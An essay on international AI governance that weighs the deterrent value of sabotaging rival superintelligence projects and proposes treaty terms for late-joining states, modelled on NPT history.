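Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage might be enough to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. In their view, rivals would respond to any such attempt first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing the state's data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

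The threat of sabotaging an AI project is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear war, because a failed project would do a government much less harm. Let *V* be what a government expects to gain if its project succeeds, *C* what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and *s* the chance that the sabotage works. The project is worth trying unless *s* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). If the gain is twice the loss, sabotage must work more than two-thirds of the time to deter the government. If the gain is ten times the loss, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. A government is therefore harder to deter if it thinks superintelligence would be more decisive.

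A government can also run several projects at once. If its rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 27 per cent chance that at least one of three projects survives.

Rivals must also be willing to act. In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. The Soviet Union was not interested, the United States held back, and China tested its bomb. China was then a poor country without nuclear weapons, whereas bombing an American or Chinese data centre today would mean attacking a nuclear-armed power over a project whose danger nobody could measure. Covert sabotage is more believable, but the victim may repair the damage, and a secret attack does little to warn other states.

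The threat is most plausible against a weaker state with one or two large data centres and no way to replace its chips. Between the United States and China, it looks too uncertain to replace an agreement, and it could even undermine one. Scher and colleagues want members to gather their chips in declared sites partly because these are easier to disable, so a government that joined would be giving its rivals a list of targets. The agreement should at least forbid attacks on any site that inspectors have recently cleared, a protection the NPT did not give Iran.

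### Terms for latecomers

The NPT is open to any state at any time, but only on its original terms, which is why India got its exemption outside the treaty. An AI agreement that set the same ceiling for every state would need fewer exceptions, but its drafters would still have to decide what a state that joins late may keep.

Scher and colleagues would let members keep using large models that existed when the agreement took effect. The draft doesn't clearly settle what happens to a model that a state trains after that date but before joining. If the state can keep the model, it gains by waiting to join, because it would have a model no other member may build. If it has to delete the model, it has less reason to join and a strong reason to hide a copy. The agreement could let the state run the model in monitored data centres but forbid further training and any transfer of the weights. This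 would reduce the advantage of waiting but not eliminate it.

Special terms strengthen an agreement when they bring in a state that matters and commit it to something it was not already doing. India mattered, but its 2008 nuclear deal added little restraint on its weapons. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT on the ordinary terms, so other states could not cite it as a precedent for special terms.

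Members should publish the terms for latecomers before anyone asks. When Pakistan and Israel sought exemptions like India's, published conditions would have made it easier to refuse the requests, or to grant them for a good reason. The terms should also get worse the longer a state waits to join. Scher and colleagues would let the council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Founding members could then receive a larger share of that supply than states that joined later.

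Some governments may accept the limits but be unable or unwilling to become members. Taiwan, which most countries don't recognise as a state, admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, where Taiwan matters much more because it makes most of the advanced chips. India could use the same route if it objected on principle to joining. It would accept the limits, admit inspectors and receive chips, but have no vote.

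A seat on the executive council would be a riskier concession. The council would approve surprise inspections by consensus, so a new member could block inspections of friendly states. It might also be able to block the next applicant, as India could have blocked Pakistan if the Nuclear Suppliers Group had admitted only India in 2016.
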